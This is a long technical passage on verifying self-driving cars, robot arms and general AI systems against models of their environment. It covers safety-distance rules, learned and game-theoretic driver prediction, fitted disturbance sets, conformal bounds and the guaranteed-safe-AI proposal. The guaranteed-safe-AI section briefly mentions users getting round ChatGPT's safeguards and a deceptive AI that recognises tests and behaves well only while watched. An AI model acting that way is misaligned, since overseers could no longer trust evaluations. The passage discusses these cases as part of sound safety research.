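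With the first set of RSS values, the van needs 120 metres to the driver behind and, if the car ahead also travels at 30 metres per second, 61 metres in front. A busy lane that carries 1,800 cars an hour at this speed has a car every 60 metres on average, so the van would need about three times the average spacing, plus room for itself. Under set-based prediction, the 20-metre gap is also too small, because the driver behind may legally keep her speed or accelerate. If she accelerates at 2 m/s², she reaches the van after 2.6 seconds. The van therefore stops at the end of its lane and needs an even larger gap to merge from a standstill.

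Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that a rule can be valid but useless. Their example is a car that changes lanes only if everybody else could carry on undisturbed, which they write would block traffic in most societies. RSS assumes the driver behind will brake after her response time, but it also requires room in case the van brakes at 8 m/s² just after merging. Even if she slowed to the van's speed, the required distance would be 78 metres.

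Defenders of fixed limits can reply that these distances come from poor parameter values, since stronger guaranteed braking and a shorter response time reduce them considerably. Certad and colleagues cite a study in the CARLA simulator in which assertive driving was the most useful style and still respected the RSS safety boundaries. Defenders could also reply that the van can signal and wait until somebody opens a gap, much like the RSS rule that right of way is given, not taken. This works if drivers are generous, but on a crowded motorway, a car that drops back to restore its distance also creates a space for another driver to fill.

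Extra caution can cause collisions. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), which explains the logic behind the RSS rules, notes that proper responses may be quite harsh. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled its software because of unexpected braking. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* says such braking may lead a close-following vehicle to hit the car. Smart Cities Dive reports that an investigation into the braking began in December 2022, after three Cruise cars with safety drivers on board braked hard and were hit from behind. The cars may not have used RSS, but the collisions show why a braking rule has to account for traffic behind as well as in front.

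### Learning what drivers usually do

A prediction network trained on recorded traffic can distinguish common reactions from rare ones. From the last few seconds of movement, it might give a 98 per cent probability that the driver behind the van will slow down and a 2 per cent probability that she will not. The planner can then choose a path that keeps the probability of a collision below a stated threshold. A 2 per cent chance of a collision would still be far too high, so the safety of the merge depends on the unusual drivers, about whom the recordings contain the least information.

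Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to such a network. Engineers compare its forecasts with recordings of road users that were kept out of training, then draw a region around each forecast large enough to contain, say, 95 per cent of the real paths. The proof treats the region as a bounded set, as Geng and colleagues did with position errors on the small racing car. The method needs no assumption about why people drive as they do, and the regions are usually much smaller than the set of all legal motions. Chen et al. use a similar method for their learned bounds.

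The guarantee is an average over encounters like those in the recordings. If one vehicle in 200 moves unusually, the regions could miss every such vehicle and still contain 99.5 per cent of all paths. Raising the coverage to 99.9 per cent would force the regions to include most of these unusual vehicles, but it would also require many more recordings and make the regions larger for all other vehicles.

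Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why more testing cannot easily show that a self-driving car is safe. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours, and suggest that society would want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, which means one per billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours of driving is 30 billion miles. Even a test that long would prove little, because a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours would complete it without any about 37 per cent of the time. After any change to the driving software, the test would have to start again.

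Simulation does not remove the problem, because people's reactions depend on how the car drives. In another of their arguments, a simulator perfectly predicts the accident rate of one driving program. Engineers then change the program so that, with a probability of one in 100 million, it does something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not model that confusion, even though all its earlier predictions matched reality. A network trained on recordings has the same weakness, because it learned how people respond to the drivers in the recordings, and they may respond differently to a driverless van.

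Supporters of probability models can answer that fixed limits also come from data or somebody's judgement, and that calling a limit "reasonable" hides the chance that a driver will exceed it. Engineers can compare a stated failure rate with experience and correct it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept statistics for sensors, which they propose to validate offline with about 100,000 hours of recordings and at least two independent systems to detect each object. They object to statistical validation of driving decisions, because those decisions change what other drivers do next.

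### Drivers who react to the car

A game model is meant to represent that reaction. Each driver in it has ordinary aims, unlike the opponent in the earlier safety games, who wanted a crash. The model assigns penalties to lost time, hard braking and collisions, often estimated from recorded driving, and assumes that the driver responds to the car in whatever way gives the lowest total penalty. For the driver behind the van, braking at 1.25 m/s² carries a small penalty and a collision carries a very large one, so the model predicts that she will make room, which lets the van merge.

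Sadigh, Seshia and two colleagues showed in 2016 that a car can plan with such a model. In their driving simulator, the car merged in front of people to make them slow down, and backed up slightly at a junction to encourage them to go first. It chose these signals by predicting how people would respond, not by following rules programmed for each situation. The people in the study did tend to respond as intended. This is the best evidence for game models because it comes from real human reactions, but it covers only a few situations in a simulator, where mistakes can't injure anyone.

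A safety proof based on such a model applies only to drivers who notice the car and weigh costs as the model assumes. If the driver behind the van looks at her phone for four seconds, she may hit it without braking. She isn't reacting to the van, so better estimates of her costs would not predict the crash.

Even attentive, sensible drivers can be hard to predict. When two cars meet at a narrow bridge, either one can sensibly go first while the other waits. The model therefore gives two stable outcomes, and if the drivers expect different ones, both wait or both go. Drivers may also change their behaviour once they learn how self-driving cars react. If they discover that these cars always give way, they have a reason to push in front of them, although nobody did so in the recordings.

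One answer is to plan with the game model and use a stricter model for safety. The van can begin to move over while it still has room to return to its lane, and commit only after the driver behind has started to slow. If the game model is wrong, the van loses time but does not crash. This is slower than relying on the game model's prediction, and it doesn't help at the end of the lane, where the van has no room to return.

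### Writing traffic assumptions as a program

Whichever model engineers choose, other people need to be able to read and dispute its assumptions. Scenic is a programming language for writing those assumptions in a readable form. A Scenic program describes a set of traffic scenes, with constraints on where cars may be and a probability distribution over the possibilities that remain. One line might place a car anywhere along the middle of a lane, with each position equally likely, and another might put a second car 5 to 8 metres behind it. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that draws scenes from such a program, runs them in a simulator and measures how close each run came to breaking a stated requirement. The toolkit can use these measurements to choose the next scenes and direct the search towards failures.

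In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down car behind traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the simulated car was supposed to change lanes when they were less than 15 metres away. VerifAI varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the car being controlled. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car was orange, so the controlled car began changing lanes too late and crashed.

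Dreossi and colleagues also recreated a March 2017 collision in Tempe, Arizona. An autonomous car was driving straight through a junction when a driver turning left hit it. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other until just before the impact. The researchers varied the starting positions and added a simulated warning from the junction to find out how early the warning had to arrive for emergency braking to avoid the crash reliably.

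This method can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. The junction program also makes the turning driver follow an ideal path taken from map data, so the simulated driver never hesitates, cuts the corner or reacts to the other car. A reader can see that assumption in the program and replace it, which is much harder to do with the assumptions a prediction network has learned from millions of recorded paths.

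### Wrong predictions on public roads

Recall reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe how deployed driverless cars have misjudged other vehicles. The companies do not claim to have proved these cars safe against a model of traffic, so these are prediction errors rather than failed proofs. We cannot tell from the reports how common such errors are, because they omit the number of encounters that went well.

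On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then blocked its view of the front one. When the bus slowed, the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving and take the rear with it, so the car braked too late. A fixed-limit rule would not have needed this prediction, because it requires the car to be ready for the vehicle ahead to brake hard at any moment. It would still have needed correct measurements of the rear section and enough room after the bus pulled out.

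In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says the software may have predicted the towed vehicle's motion incorrectly, and describes such encounters as exceptionally rare. The recall covered 444 systems. As in the earlier example of low sun, the two errors were not independent, because both cars ran software with the same fault and met the same pickup.

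An empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) concerns vehicles that creep out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stop. At speeds above 40 miles per hour, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would continue into the lane, and plan a path that left too little time to respond if it stopped instead. The software predicted the more aggressive behaviour, and the driver did something ordinary. A set of legal motions would have included both stopping and continuing, and a less certain probability model would also have covered both.

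More recent recalls are less clearly about prediction. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into the driverless-car company Avride after 21 incidents, and its opening document, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), describes lane changes into other vehicles. Avride filed a recall in August. *Ads software may cause unexpected vehicle movement* (2026) reports that the recall covers 223 vehicles, whose software could make them merge or change lanes without yielding or keeping a safe distance. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) refers to inaccurate sideways manoeuvres made "with high confidence". The software may have mispredicted what other drivers would do, or predicted it correctly and chosen a bad manoeuvre.

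Set-based prediction relies on traffic law to keep its sets small, but an officer at a junction can change what is legal with a hand signal. One Waymo recall involved a person directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a collision after a car followed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view.

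## Measuring the error of a model on real machines

Engineers can test their own machine as often as they like, which they cannot do with other drivers' hard braking. By recording how far the machine departs from its equations in these tests, they can estimate how large a disturbance the proof has to allow for.

### From recordings to a disturbance set

Take a model that moves in time steps, with an error term added:

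x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k), with w(k) in W

If sensors measure the whole state, the engineers can compute the model's residual at every recorded step, as with the drone models:

r(k+1) = x(k+1) − f(x(k), u(k))

*To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) fits such sets for a cart-pole, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor. It centres W on the smallest box that contains all the residuals and requires W to account for predictions several steps ahead.

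Suppose a model of a car's speed has residuals between −0.03 and 0.02 metres per second. If W contains this interval, the model can reproduce the recorded run, with w equal to the residual at each step. The model therefore conforms to the recordings, and a verifier can check the controller against the model with this W. However, the proof must also cover runs in which every error has the same sign. After ten steps, the modelled speed can be 0.3 metres per second too low, even if the real residuals mostly cancelled out.

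Many machines have states that no sensor measures, so engineers cannot compute these residuals directly. In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* (2021), Liu, Schürmann and Althoff use reachset conformance, a condition that needs only the measured outputs. For each recording, they give the model the recorded starting state and commands, then compute its reachable set at every time t. The model conforms if the measured output lies inside that set at every t in every recording.

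A huge W always passes this test, so they look for the W that keeps the reachable sets as small as possible. This is easy for linear equations because the effect of the disturbance does not depend on the commands. They subtract the model's undisturbed prediction from each recording and fit a single set around all the differences, which takes a computer a few seconds.

Over-approximation keeps a safety proof sound but would be a mistake when fitting W. If the computed set is larger than the true reachable set, a recording could lie in the excess, and the model would seem to explain a behaviour it cannot produce. The fit therefore needs the exact reachable set or a smaller one.

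### A robot arm with six joints

Liu and colleagues applied this method to a Schunk LWA-4P, an arm with six joints. Every 4 milliseconds, a computer reads the joint positions and sends new motor commands. The controller is a conventional one, but engineers could use a W measured in this way to verify a neural controller too. It first cancels the arm's known weight and inertia, so that each joint should accelerate exactly as commanded. It then corrects errors with

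u = q_d″ + ω²(q_d − q) + 2ζω(q_d′ − q′)

where q is the joint's angle, q_d is the desired angle, ω determines how strongly the controller corrects errors, and ζ sets the damping. The cancellation is imperfect, so the model adds a disturbance to each joint's velocity and acceleration.

The team recorded 33 minutes and 20 seconds of movement between random positions, with ω set by hand to 20. They treated every sampling instant as the start of a new test case, which gave 497,880 cases for each joint. They then fitted W for several models that differ in how much of the surrounding electronics they include. One optional part is the observer, a program that estimates joint velocities from the measured positions. Another is the delay of one sampling period in each direction.

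For each model, an optimiser chose the ω and ζ that gave the smallest tracking error, and the team ran the resulting controller on the real arm. The table shows the results for the first joint. The predicted error combines position and velocity.

| What the model includes | Acceleration disturbance in W | Chosen ω | Predicted error | Result on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm only | ±2.20 rad/s² | 98 | 0.21 | Unstable |
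| Arm and observer | ±1.73 rad/s² | 40 | 0.29 | Unstable |
| Arm and delay | ±1.78 rad/s² | 35 | 0.31 | Stayed within the model |
| Arm, observer and delay | ±0.76 rad/s² | 19 | 0.37 | Stayed within the model |

All four models conformed to the original recordings. The least realistic one predicted the smallest error, and its controller made the arm unstable.

The delay explains much of this. If a controller damps motion using a velocity measured τ seconds earlier, the motion becomes unstable once the damping gain times τ exceeds about 1.57. The arm-only model led to a gain of 2ζω = 197 per second. With a total delay of 8 milliseconds, the product is already 1.57, and the position correction destabilizes the motion further. The most complete model led to a gain of 39 per second, which gives a product of only 0.31.

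The delay was hard to notice in the original recordings. At ω = 20 a command changes only slightly in 8 milliseconds, so the error from the delay was small enough to fit inside W. A stronger controller changes its commands faster, so the same delay causes errors larger than W allows. A W measured with one controller may therefore be too small for another, especially if an optimiser chose the new controller using the faulty model.

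Liu and colleagues deal with this by running the new controller, checking whether the new recordings conform to the model, and refitting the model if they do not. The most complete model passed for all six joints after one round. The model with a delay but no observer needed a second round for two joints, and the acceleration disturbance for the sixth joint grew from 4.71 to 6.59 rad/s².

For five of the six joints, the most complete model led to an ω within 2 of the hand-tuned value, so the main benefit was a bound on the tracking error. That bound depends on W still holding later, and half an hour of recordings cannot show whether it will after a year of wear on the arm.

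### Fitting a network to the gap

A W of fixed size is wasteful if a model is accurate in some states and poor in others. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, use a neural network to let the bound vary. For each state variable, their gap function γ has to satisfy

|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

where f gives the next state according to a simple mathematical model and f̂ gives the next state according to a detailed simulator.

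They choose sample states and commands so that every possible state is within a distance εₓ of a sample, and every command within εᵤ. For each pair of a sampled state and a sampled command, they run both the model and the simulator for one time step and record the difference. They then train the network so that its output is at least as large as the recorded difference at every sample. The output must also stay below a ceiling η, which they lower as far as training allows.

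This covers only the samples. To extend the bound to every state and command, Sangeerth and Jagtap assume that the gap is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its steepness has a limit. If the gap changes by at most Lₓ per unit of state and Lᵤ per unit of command, and the network's own steepness is at most L₁, then the gap anywhere is at most

γ(x, u) + L₁√(εₓ² + εᵤ²) + Lₓεₓ + Lᵤεᵤ

The training method enforces the limit on the network's steepness. The steepness of the gap is harder to establish. Nobody has a formula for the simulator's behaviour, so the researchers estimate Lₓ and Lᵤ from finitely many samples. If the gap rises sharply between two samples, the estimates may be too low, and the guarantee for the whole state space fails.

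One of the two examples is a small robot with wheels that let it drive sideways. The model adds speed times 0.3 seconds to the position at each step. For the first coordinate, the ceiling η was 0.11. With L₁ = 10, Lₓ and Lᵤ close to 1, εₓ = 0.01 and εᵤ = 0.014, the extra terms add about 0.20, nearly twice η. At a point where the network's output reaches 0.11, the total is 0.31. The robot moves at most 0.30 in one step, so no command could guarantee progress there.

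Most of that margin comes from the steepness allowed to the network. A constant bound of 0.11 has no steepness, so it would need a margin of only 0.02, for a total of 0.13 everywhere. On these figures, the constant would be a better bound than the network at every sample. A flatter network or closer samples would reduce the network's margin, but this robot has two state variables and two commands, so halving both spacings would require 16 times as many samples.

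The experiments still show why including the gap matters. A controller designed for the simple model drove the robot into an obstacle in the Gazebo simulator, while one designed with the gap function reached its target. A pendulum simulated in PyBullet stayed within its limits only when the design included the gap. But both simulators stand in for reality, so these results concern the gap between the model and a simulator, despite the "Sim2Real" in the title. Sangeerth and Jagtap leave tests on real machines to future work.

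### What a series of successful runs can show

Engineers can avoid the smoothness assumption by running the real machine many times and counting failures. A failure might be a collision, or a run that leaves the model's reachable set. If the true failure rate is at least ε, the probability of N independent runs without a failure is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. To make this probability no larger than δ, the engineers need

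N ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

After enough runs without a failure, testers can state with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is below ε. At 95 per cent confidence, this takes 299 runs for a failure rate of 1 per cent and 2,995 runs for a rate of 0.1 per cent.

The formula requires independent runs that played no part in choosing the bound. The arm's 497,880 test cases meet neither condition. Neighbouring cases start 4 milliseconds apart and contain mostly the same movement, and Liu and colleagues chose W to fit all the cases. Engineers who fit an interval to the same runs they use as evidence need more runs. For an interval from the smallest to the largest of N independent errors, the same 1 per cent and 95 per cent require 473 runs.

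Conformal prediction, the method behind the regions around traffic forecasts, bounds the error itself. For each of n runs that played no part in building the model, the engineers calculate a score, such as the greatest distance between the predicted and the actual path, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The bound is the score at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and ε = 0.05, this is the 95th score. A new run's score will be at or below the bound with a probability of at least 1 − ε, because the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This requires the new run to come from the same conditions as the others, so that their order would not matter. If the formula gives a position beyond n, there are too few runs for any finite bound. For ε = 0.05, the minimum is 19 runs.

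For ε = 0.01, conformal prediction requires at least 99 runs, far fewer than 299, because its guarantee is weaker. Its 99 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have recorded. With one particular set, there is a 37 per cent chance that new runs will exceed the bound more than 1 per cent of the time. With 299 runs, that chance is 5 per cent.

### Fitted bounds on new recordings

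Some recent hardware studies have tested their fitted sets on recordings they did not use for fitting. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) fits a model and its disturbance to three runs of a one-tenth-scale car, totaling 261 time steps, then tests the result on a separate run. The table compares the share of measurements that should fall inside the computed sets with the share that did.

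| Target | Measured |
|---|---|
| 90% | 96.4% |
| 95% | 98.2% |
| 99% | 98.2% |

The paper counts this as a success, although the last figure is just below the 99 per cent target. The percentages would fit a run of 56 steps with one or two outside the sets. If so, we can't conclude much from a single miss about whether the target holds. Steps from the same run are also related, so the test is weak evidence about other runs. A more useful result for engineers is that a disturbance set fitted to one run was too optimistic and did not hold for new data. The fit needed several runs to capture how much the car's behaviour varies from run to run.

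*Staying on Spec* (2026) reports a maritime test with more runs. In two of 60 trials in waves, the measured disturbance fell outside the set that the researchers had assumed to compute the reachable sets. If the trials were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The paper notes that such a disturbance does not necessarily push the vehicle out of its reachable set, because the calculation emphasises worst-case behaviour. But the trials drew their commands from the same distribution as the calculation, so they do not show how well the set would hold for a controller that steers differently.

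Sangeerth and Jagtap cite a 2023 paper by Akella, Ubellacker and Ames that quantifies the whole gap between simulation and reality as a single number, with a probabilistic guarantee.

### When conditions change

The count of successful runs and the conformal bound both stop applying once conditions change. Suppose a delivery robot completes 299 runs on dry floors without a failure, which supports a failure rate below 1 per cent. If the floor is wet on one day in ten and the robot fails in 40 per cent of runs on those days, its overall failure rate could be 4.9 per cent. The arithmetic for the dry runs was correct, but those runs gave no information about wet floors, and more of them would only increase the engineers' confidence about dry floors.

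Including wet runs in the right proportion would make a 95 per cent bound valid on average but, as with the traffic forecasts, the bound could still fail on half of all wet days. A separate bound for wet floors avoids this if the robot can tell when the floor is wet.

Changing the controller also changes the conditions, so a failure rate or a bound on whole runs no longer applies. A disturbance set for single time steps is easier to reuse, because it still applies if the new controller visits similar states, issues similar commands and does not expose an effect that the model omits, such as the delay.

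### Training a controller for an uncertain model

Once engineers know roughly how wrong the model is, they can train the controller to tolerate that error. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) does this for a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The pendulum weighs 150 grams and is half a metre long, and the motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. The actual torque may differ from the commanded torque by up to 25 per cent, and the difference may change at every moment.

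They train the controller together with a function that must not increase from one step to the next, like the Lyapunov functions used for drones. In each round, the program samples random states and torque errors. It also searches for the combinations that violate the condition most, by repeatedly moving in the direction that worsens the violation. Training then adjusts the controller and the function to remove these violations. When the search stops finding any, the program tries a larger region. Finally, the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN checks the condition for every state and every allowed error in the region, except in a tiny area around the upright position.

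The table gives the area of the certified region, measured in angle times angular velocity. The baseline is a faster method that replaces each curved function with quadratic bounds.

| Method | Certified area | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.03 minutes |
| Original controller, checked with alpha-beta-CROWN | 6.0 | 21 minutes |
| Original controller, retrained function | 7.1 | 106 minutes |
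| Retrained controller and function | 8.1 | 115 minutes |

The final region is about ten times as large as the baseline's, but most of the improvement came from the better verifier. Adversarial training then added 35 per cent. The verifier also accounts for most of the improvement in the paper's most prominent figure, a region 78 times as large. That figure comes from a separate experiment with an outside torque of up to a tenth of the motor's limit, where changing the verifier alone made the region 51 times as large.

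The 25 per cent error is proportional to the command, so it is zero whenever the command is zero. It therefore leaves out some common faults, such as a small constant offset in the motor, or a delay, where an old command may still be acting when the current one is zero. Engineers who wanted to use this proof for a real pendulum would have to check that the pendulum's errors have this form, using recordings that the study does not include.

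### Proofs about models identified from data

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, start without the numbers in the equations. They assume that the motion has the form

x′ = A Z(x, u)

where Z is a known list of functions, such as the pendulum's speed and the sine of its angle, and the matrix A says how much each contributes. They calculate A from measurements of the state, the command and the rate of change, then train a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function for the resulting model. If the measurements are exact and the list includes every function that matters, a few dozen samples are enough. They used 50 for an iron ball held up by a magnet and 300 for a chaotic system with three variables.

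Many matrices fit the data when measurements are inexact, so the proof requires the Lyapunov function to decrease for every matrix consistent with the samples and the assumed limit on their errors. In a pendulum example with 50 samples, each measured rate of change may be wrong by up to 0.01. The automated solver dReal confirmed that the function decreases for all of these matrices at angles of up to 3.14 radians either way and speeds of up to 2 radians per second, except in a small ball around the upright position.

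Inside that ball, Hu and colleagues use a separate argument that depends on a limit on how strongly the equations curve. They estimate this limit as the largest curvature found at many sampled points. The estimate would be too low if the equations curved more strongly between those points, so this part of the result is less rigorous than the rest.

Hu and colleagues report that the proof gets harder as the number of samples grows, although they still obtained one with 1,000 samples. The method allows the error in every sample to be as bad as possible and does not assume that errors average out, so its limit on their combined size grows with the square root of the number of samples. That limit is 0.1 for 50 samples and about 0.45 for 1,000.

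All the data came from simulating equations whose terms were all on the list. A real pendulum's bearing might stick, and no choice of A would reproduce this if the list contained no function for it. The proof covers errors in the measurements used to build the model, but not a gust of wind while the controller is running. To cover both the sticking and the gust, the engineers would need to add a disturbance set W to the identified model, much as they would for the remaining error of a drone's residual model.

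### Contact and friction

These methods work best when a small error in the state leads to a small error in the next state, which is no longer true when a foot or gripper touches a surface. Suppose a robot's foot comes down at half a metre per second onto a hard floor that is 1 millimetre lower than in the model. The modelled foot stops 2 milliseconds before the real one, and during that time the model's velocity is wrong by half a metre per second. Halving the height error would halve the duration of the mismatch but would not reduce the velocity error.

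If a measurement falls within those 2 milliseconds, a single box W fitted to the recordings has to allow a velocity error of 0.5 metres per second. The box then allows that error at every step, including when the foot is in the air. With steps of 4 milliseconds, the modelled foot could gain 5 metres per second in 40 milliseconds without touching anything. No controller could be proved safe against such a model, although the real foot may land well every time.

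Forces are just as sensitive. If the model treats the floor as a spring with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, a 1-millimetre error in the foot's height changes the predicted force by 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram load. A softer spring would reduce the force error but would let the modelled foot sink further into the floor than a real one.

Friction can also turn a small error into a large one. If a gripper pushes a 2-kilogram block on a table with a force of 9.7 newtons and the coefficient of static friction is 0.50, friction can resist up to 9.8 newtons and the block stays where it is. If the coefficient is 0.49, friction can resist only 9.6 newtons and the block slides. Friction usually drops once the block is sliding. With a sliding coefficient of 0.40, the block moves 46 centimetres in the first second, so a 2 per cent error in the coefficient of static friction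 can determine whether the block stays on the table or falls off.

A simulation gap function has the same difficulty, because its guarantee requires a limit on how steeply the gap changes from state to state. If the velocity error grows from zero to 0.5 metres per second over 1 millimetre of height, its steepness is 500 per second. With samples 0.01 metres away, as for the wheeled robot, the margin for unsampled states would be 5 metres per second, ten times the error itself. For a perfectly hard floor, the error jumps, so its steepness has no limit.

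Conformal prediction and counting runs do not require smoothness, so they remain valid for machines that touch things, but their bounds may be too wide to use. If a block slides in a tenth of all pushes, a region that contains 95 per cent of outcomes must include some of the slides. A planner that relies on this region must then keep the part of the table where the block could slide clear for every push.

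Engineers can keep W small by using separate equations for the foot in the air and the foot on the ground, each with its own disturbance set. They also give the floor a range of possible heights, so that uncertainty about landing affects when the model switches equations instead of enlarging W during flight. While the foot might or might not have landed, the verifier has to follow both possibilities, and with four feet there can be 16 combinations at once. Research on fitting such models to recordings is fairly recent. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) cites a 2024 conference paper, co-written by Althoff, on reachset conformance for robotic contact tasks.

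## Proposals to verify AI against a model of the world

Engineers can measure how far a robot arm's behavior departs from its equations because they can run the arm repeatedly under similar conditions. Some researchers want comparable guarantees for much more general AI systems, such as one that designs DNA sequences or manages a power grid. The environment model would have to describe whatever the system could affect, which may include human bodies and whole economies.

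In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia and Wing, call this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI. They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in an AI system that could do great harm. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Test results also apply only if later inputs resemble the test inputs, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

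### Three components

The world model is an environment model with a wider scope. It describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier must show that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The verifier may produce a proof for all inputs or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing time grows. This guarantee is much weaker, because the estimate may still be too low when the computation stops.

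In their example of a self-driving car, the specification is a ranked set of driving rules. The world model covers the car's other components, the road users, the weather and the time of day. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, a backup system takes over. It follows a smaller set of safety rules and assumes less about the surroundings.

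The definition requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, so the amount of modelling depends on what the engineers want to prove. They can show that a car can stop in time by modelling distances, speeds and brakes, but to show that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, they would have to predict what people do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn against replacing harm with something easier to measure, because the substitute may match human judgement in ordinary situations but stop matching it once a capable system optimises for the substitute.

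### Grading the model and the verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | What the proof uses as its world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which testers compare with models made by people |
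| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

The image generators that replaced cameras in the taxiing and braking proofs fit level 1 best. A proof that a program never outputs a particular sequence of letters could reach level 5, since it covers only what happens inside the program.

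Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers write by hand for known or controllable settings to reach level 4 or 5, which seems too generous. For self-driving cars, they cite 2020 work by Ivanov's team, which wrote the hallway car's lidar formula by hand. An expert could audit every term of that formula, which suggests level 3, but the formula left out reflective walls, which caused the real car to crash.

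Verifiers have their own scale, from 0 to 10. The lowest level provides no guarantee, and the next few use increasingly systematic tests. At levels 4 and 5, a program searches automatically for failures. A search at level 6 or 7 would cover every input if it ran forever, and at level 8 the engineers also know how much remains uncovered when they stop. Level 9 provides a sound upper bound, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that no person could follow.

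The two scales are independent. The braking proof combined a verifier near level 9 with a world model at level 1, and better verification would not have made the generated images more like real ones.

### When nobody knows which model is right

Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish Bayesian from Knightian uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty can be expressed as probabilities, such as a 90 per cent chance that one model of a chemical plant is correct. Knightian uncertainty offers no basis for a probability, so the world model lists possibilities and the verifier has to check them all.

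For the Bayesian part, Dalrymple and colleagues propose to infer a probability for each candidate model from data, instead of choosing the best one. Suppose three models of the plant have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, and put the chance of an accident at one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 10 respectively. The overall probability of an accident is about one in 1,000, and the least likely model accounts for 99 per cent of it. An engineer who discarded that model would underestimate the risk a hundredfold. Exact calculations are usually too slow, so they suggest approximations that improve with more computation, although this does not help if the correct model is missing from the candidates.

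They suggest treating human behaviour as Knightian uncertainty, by specifying a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. A model that predicts human behaviour accurately would probably be too complicated to inspect. The highway proof took the same approach, and assumed only that the car ahead could brake at any rate up to a limit.

They also give a simple formula for doubts about the model as a whole. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each, the real system meets the specification with a probability of at least

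(1 − ε)ⁿ

This holds if ε remains a valid limit after any number of correct steps. With ten steps a second and ε equal to one in a million, the formula guarantees a probability of about 96 per cent for an hour but only 42 per cent for a day. The real system may do better, since an error in the model need not cause harm. Justifying ε is harder. Testers who count successful runs would need about three million independent steps without an error to support a value of one in a million at 95 per cent confidence.

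Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want experts to audit the world model and want monitors to compare it with observations during operation. Operators could also authorise the AI system for a limited period, so that the world model has to cover less of the future. When the period ends, they would switch the system to a safe mode unless it passes verification again.

### Proof as the only path

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the co-authors, had made stronger claims in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They call proof the only path to controllable AI with general human-level abilities, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They imagine a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. In their proposal, computer chips would not run uncertified programs, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would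 not operate without a proof of safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal that starts with simple devices, such as sensors and memory chips, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification. Engineers would then combine these devices into larger systems, whose proofs would build on those of the parts. The proofs have to cover the hardware because attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting its physical weaknesses. In the Rowhammer attack, for instance, a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in a neighbouring row.

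Rowhammer also shows the flaw in the argument from impossibility. The attack worked on real chips, even though programmers normally use a model of memory in which reading one row cannot change another. Tegmark and Omohundro can answer by modelling the electrical interference, but they then have to assume that no other physical effect gives attackers a way in.

### Symbols and the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs concern systems of symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. His example is a computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the system's design. This check ruled out certain design errors, but not a defective transistor or a failed landing. According to an analysis he cites, programming and software failures make up only about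 20 per cent of the risk to a Mars mission.

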